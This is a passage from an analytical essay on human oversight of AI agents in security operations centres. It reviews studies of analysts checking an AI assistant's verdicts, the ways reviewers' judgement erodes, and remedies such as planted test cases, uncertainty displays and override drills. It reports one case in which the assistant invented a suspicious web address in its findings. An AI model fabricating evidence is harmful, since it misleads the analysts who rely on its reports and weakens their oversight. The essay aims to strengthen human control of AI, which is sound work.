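The most accurate format took less than a second longer than the least accurate. But the sample was small, and because every participant had AI help, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without it. Rajhans, who works for a security company, does not report how often participants accepted wrong recommendations, though novices tended to trust the written reasons too readily. A 20-second decision is closer to a check for obvious errors than to an investigation.

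*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real work. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for 14 months and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports but cannot change anything on the network. Six other analysts, all with at least six months' experience, used it on 108 cases between late April and July 2026.

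The reviewers did more than confirm the assistant's output. They kept at least part of its text in 91 per cent of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67 per cent. In 34 cases they deleted the action it had recommended, often while keeping the rest of the report. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it.

Almost all the analysts' corrections made the response milder. They upgraded the assistant's verdict in two cases but never added a stronger action than it had proposed. In all seven cases of outright disagreement, the assistant had labelled the case malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. The researchers judged one of these a clear AI error and the rest debatable. Nobody independently rechecked the cases, so the study does not establish whether the analysts would have caught an attack that the assistant had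 labelled benign.

The three main users typically took about eight, ten and 21 minutes per case. Banstola and colleagues put the time saved at 30 to 50 per cent, based on these times and the analysts' own estimates. One analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". The analyst evidently finds the assistant useful, but this is also the kind of dependence that worried Bainbridge.

No published study appears to test analysts reviewing an AI's recommendations at the speed of a real attack. In Nyberg and colleagues' network exercise, people competed with defensive software rather than supervising it, and the attacker needed about two hours. How often working analysts accept wrong advice under pressure is therefore unknown.

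A laboratory task outside security suggests the rate could be high. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people averaged 87 per cent accuracy when an AI gave them instant, correct cues. When the instant cues were deliberately misleading and the workload was high, accuracy fell to 50 per cent. Simulated groups of eight reached 74 per cent with misleading cues, against 99 per cent with correct ones, because the members tended to make the same mistakes. Requiring two people to approve an action may therefore add less safety than expected if both see the same bad recommendation first.

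### Where judgement gets lost

Much of a decision may already have been made before a reviewer is asked to approve it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, describes how this happens at five levels of autonomy.

- **Assistive:** The software gathers data and makes recommendations. People may become overconfident in them.
- **Advisory:** The software ranks the options. Its ranking can narrow what people consider before they start to deliberate.
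- **Supervisory:** The software carries out limited tasks while people watch, and their attention drifts.
- **Conditional:** The software chooses and acts within an approved mission, and responsibility spreads among everyone who designed or authorised it.
- **High autonomy:** The software adapts by itself, and nobody exercises judgement at the moment of action.

The advisory level is the most useful part of this list because it shows how a system can keep a human in the loop and still weaken that person's judgement. If an agent offers a choice between isolating a server and wiping it, the analyst may never think of just blocking one account. Annett and Giordano propose understandable outputs, auditable decision logs, and mandatory human approval when a situation crosses set thresholds.

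The model is presented without measurements, but researchers could test parts of it. To test its claim about the advisory level, they could ask some analysts to list possible responses before seeing the agent's options and others to do so afterwards. Shorter or more uniform lists from the second group would support the claim.

Annett and Giordano also argue that risk rises because of weak human engagement rather than autonomy itself. To test this, researchers would have to keep the software's autonomy constant, vary how engaged its reviewers are, and count the resulting mistakes. They would also need to measure engagement separately from the outcome, because otherwise they could blame any failure on weak engagement. Until someone does this, the model is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for explaining what goes wrong.

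Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew a similar conclusion from a literature review and 14 expert interviews. As agents prove useful, people review the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over authority without intending to. The paper recommends monitoring how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. A security centre could do this by tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse. If the typical approval time falls from two minutes to four seconds over a year, reviewers have probably stopped reading what they approve.

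### Making review effective

Reviewers have more time for each decision when they handle fewer, more important ones. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Security teams would also have to consider consequences, since a request to wipe a server deserves a person's attention even when the AI is confident.

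This remedy conflicts with Bainbridge's warning about lost practice, because reviewers who see only rare, difficult cases may become worse at judging them. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Analysts could similarly investigate a few ordinary alerts a day without AI.

Showing the agent's uncertainty and the consequences of its proposed action helps a reviewer decide what to check. In a useful request, the agent might state that it is 70 per cent confident, that disconnecting the server will delay 3,000 salaries, that staff can reconnect the server in ten minutes, and that it has not seen the maintenance calendar. The uncertainty also has to stay in the record after the review. In 26 of the 108 university cases, analysts deleted the assistant's doubts before filing the report, so later readers would have seen a more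 certain conclusion.

Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they tend to reduce it when people can easily check the AI's answer. At the university, analysts took only three cases to the assistant in its first four weeks, but used it much more after it started attaching screenshots of its sources. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested how people reviewed legal cases with an AI that cited its evidence. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they worked 24 to 34 per cent faster.

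Reviewers rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing the AI's. But *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying the advice can lead experienced analysts to distrust it when it is right. It suggests instead showing the evidence for and against each explanation without recommending one. Both methods take time, so they suit decisions with deadlines of minutes or hours.

Planted test cases show whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airport security systems do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A security centre could occasionally insert a request to isolate the wrong server, set up so that approving it has no effect. If reviewers reject 30 of 40 such requests, their detection rate is 75 per cent. Without this test, a low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because the agent may be making few mistakes or the reviewers may be missing them.

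Bainbridge warned that operators would distrust a computer that was deliberately made to fail more often. The centre should therefore tell reviewers about each planted mistake immediately after the test and exclude it from the agent's record. The planted mistakes should also resemble the agent's real ones, since a reviewer who catches absurd requests may still approve wrong ones that look plausible.

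**Rehearsed overrides** test whether reviewers can both spot an agent's mistakes and stop it. Kang and colleagues' measure is the probability that someone overrides the agent in time. It is more informative if reviewers aren't told during the drill that the agent has gone wrong. Suppose a reviewer takes four minutes to notice the problem, one minute to decide and ten seconds to stop the agent. A faster stop button would save at most ten seconds, whereas a clearer display might save minutes.

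None of these measures can help when the deadline is a few seconds. Bainbridge thought failures that fast required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

### Whether imperfect review is worth having

Human review can be useful without being thorough. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a team of AI agents and a person, in which errors the person caught in the agents' work made up 8 to 18 per cent of all corrections. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* reports a case study in which AI assistance cut investigations from three hours to one and analysts reversed some unintended blocks.

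People can also supply context that the software lacks. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. At the university, the assistant gave no firm verdict on 15 alerts that all involved a tool for making a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often use such tools and closed the alerts as harmless. Software could use some of this knowledge if people recorded it.

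The benefits of human review have to outweigh the harm done when reviewers block correct actions. Suppose an agent proposes isolating 1,000 machines, and 50 of those proposals are mistakes. Reviewers who stop 60 per cent of the mistakes prevent 30 wrongful isolations. If they also reject 4 per cent of the 950 correct proposals, 38 infected machines stay connected. That could be worthwhile for hospital servers, where a wrongful isolation might harm patients, but probably not for office laptops.

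Defenders of imperfect review also say that it keeps a person answerable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the danger in this the "moral crumple zone". A person with little control over an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, just as part of a car is designed to absorb the force of a crash. If a Chinese engineer had slipped malicious code past a digital escort, the escort would have entered it. Blaming someone paid $18 an hour for not understanding the code would have been unfair, and would have diverted attention from the people who designed the arrangement.

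The Cipher Brief essay accepts this objection and places more of the responsibility on developers, testers, commanders and policymakers. It cites reports that Israeli operators approved targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, faster than they could check them. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds are probably wrong, and attribute the results to the confidence level commanders chose to accept. On either account, people above the reviewer made the most important choice.

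The objection is convincing when a reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or freedom to refuse, but it does not excuse a reviewer who had all of these and didn't look at the request. Planted test cases can help to distinguish these situations. If nine out of ten competent reviewers approve the same bad request when they have 15 seconds, the manager who set that limit should answer for the result, but if nine out of ten refuse it, the reviewer who approved it should explain why.
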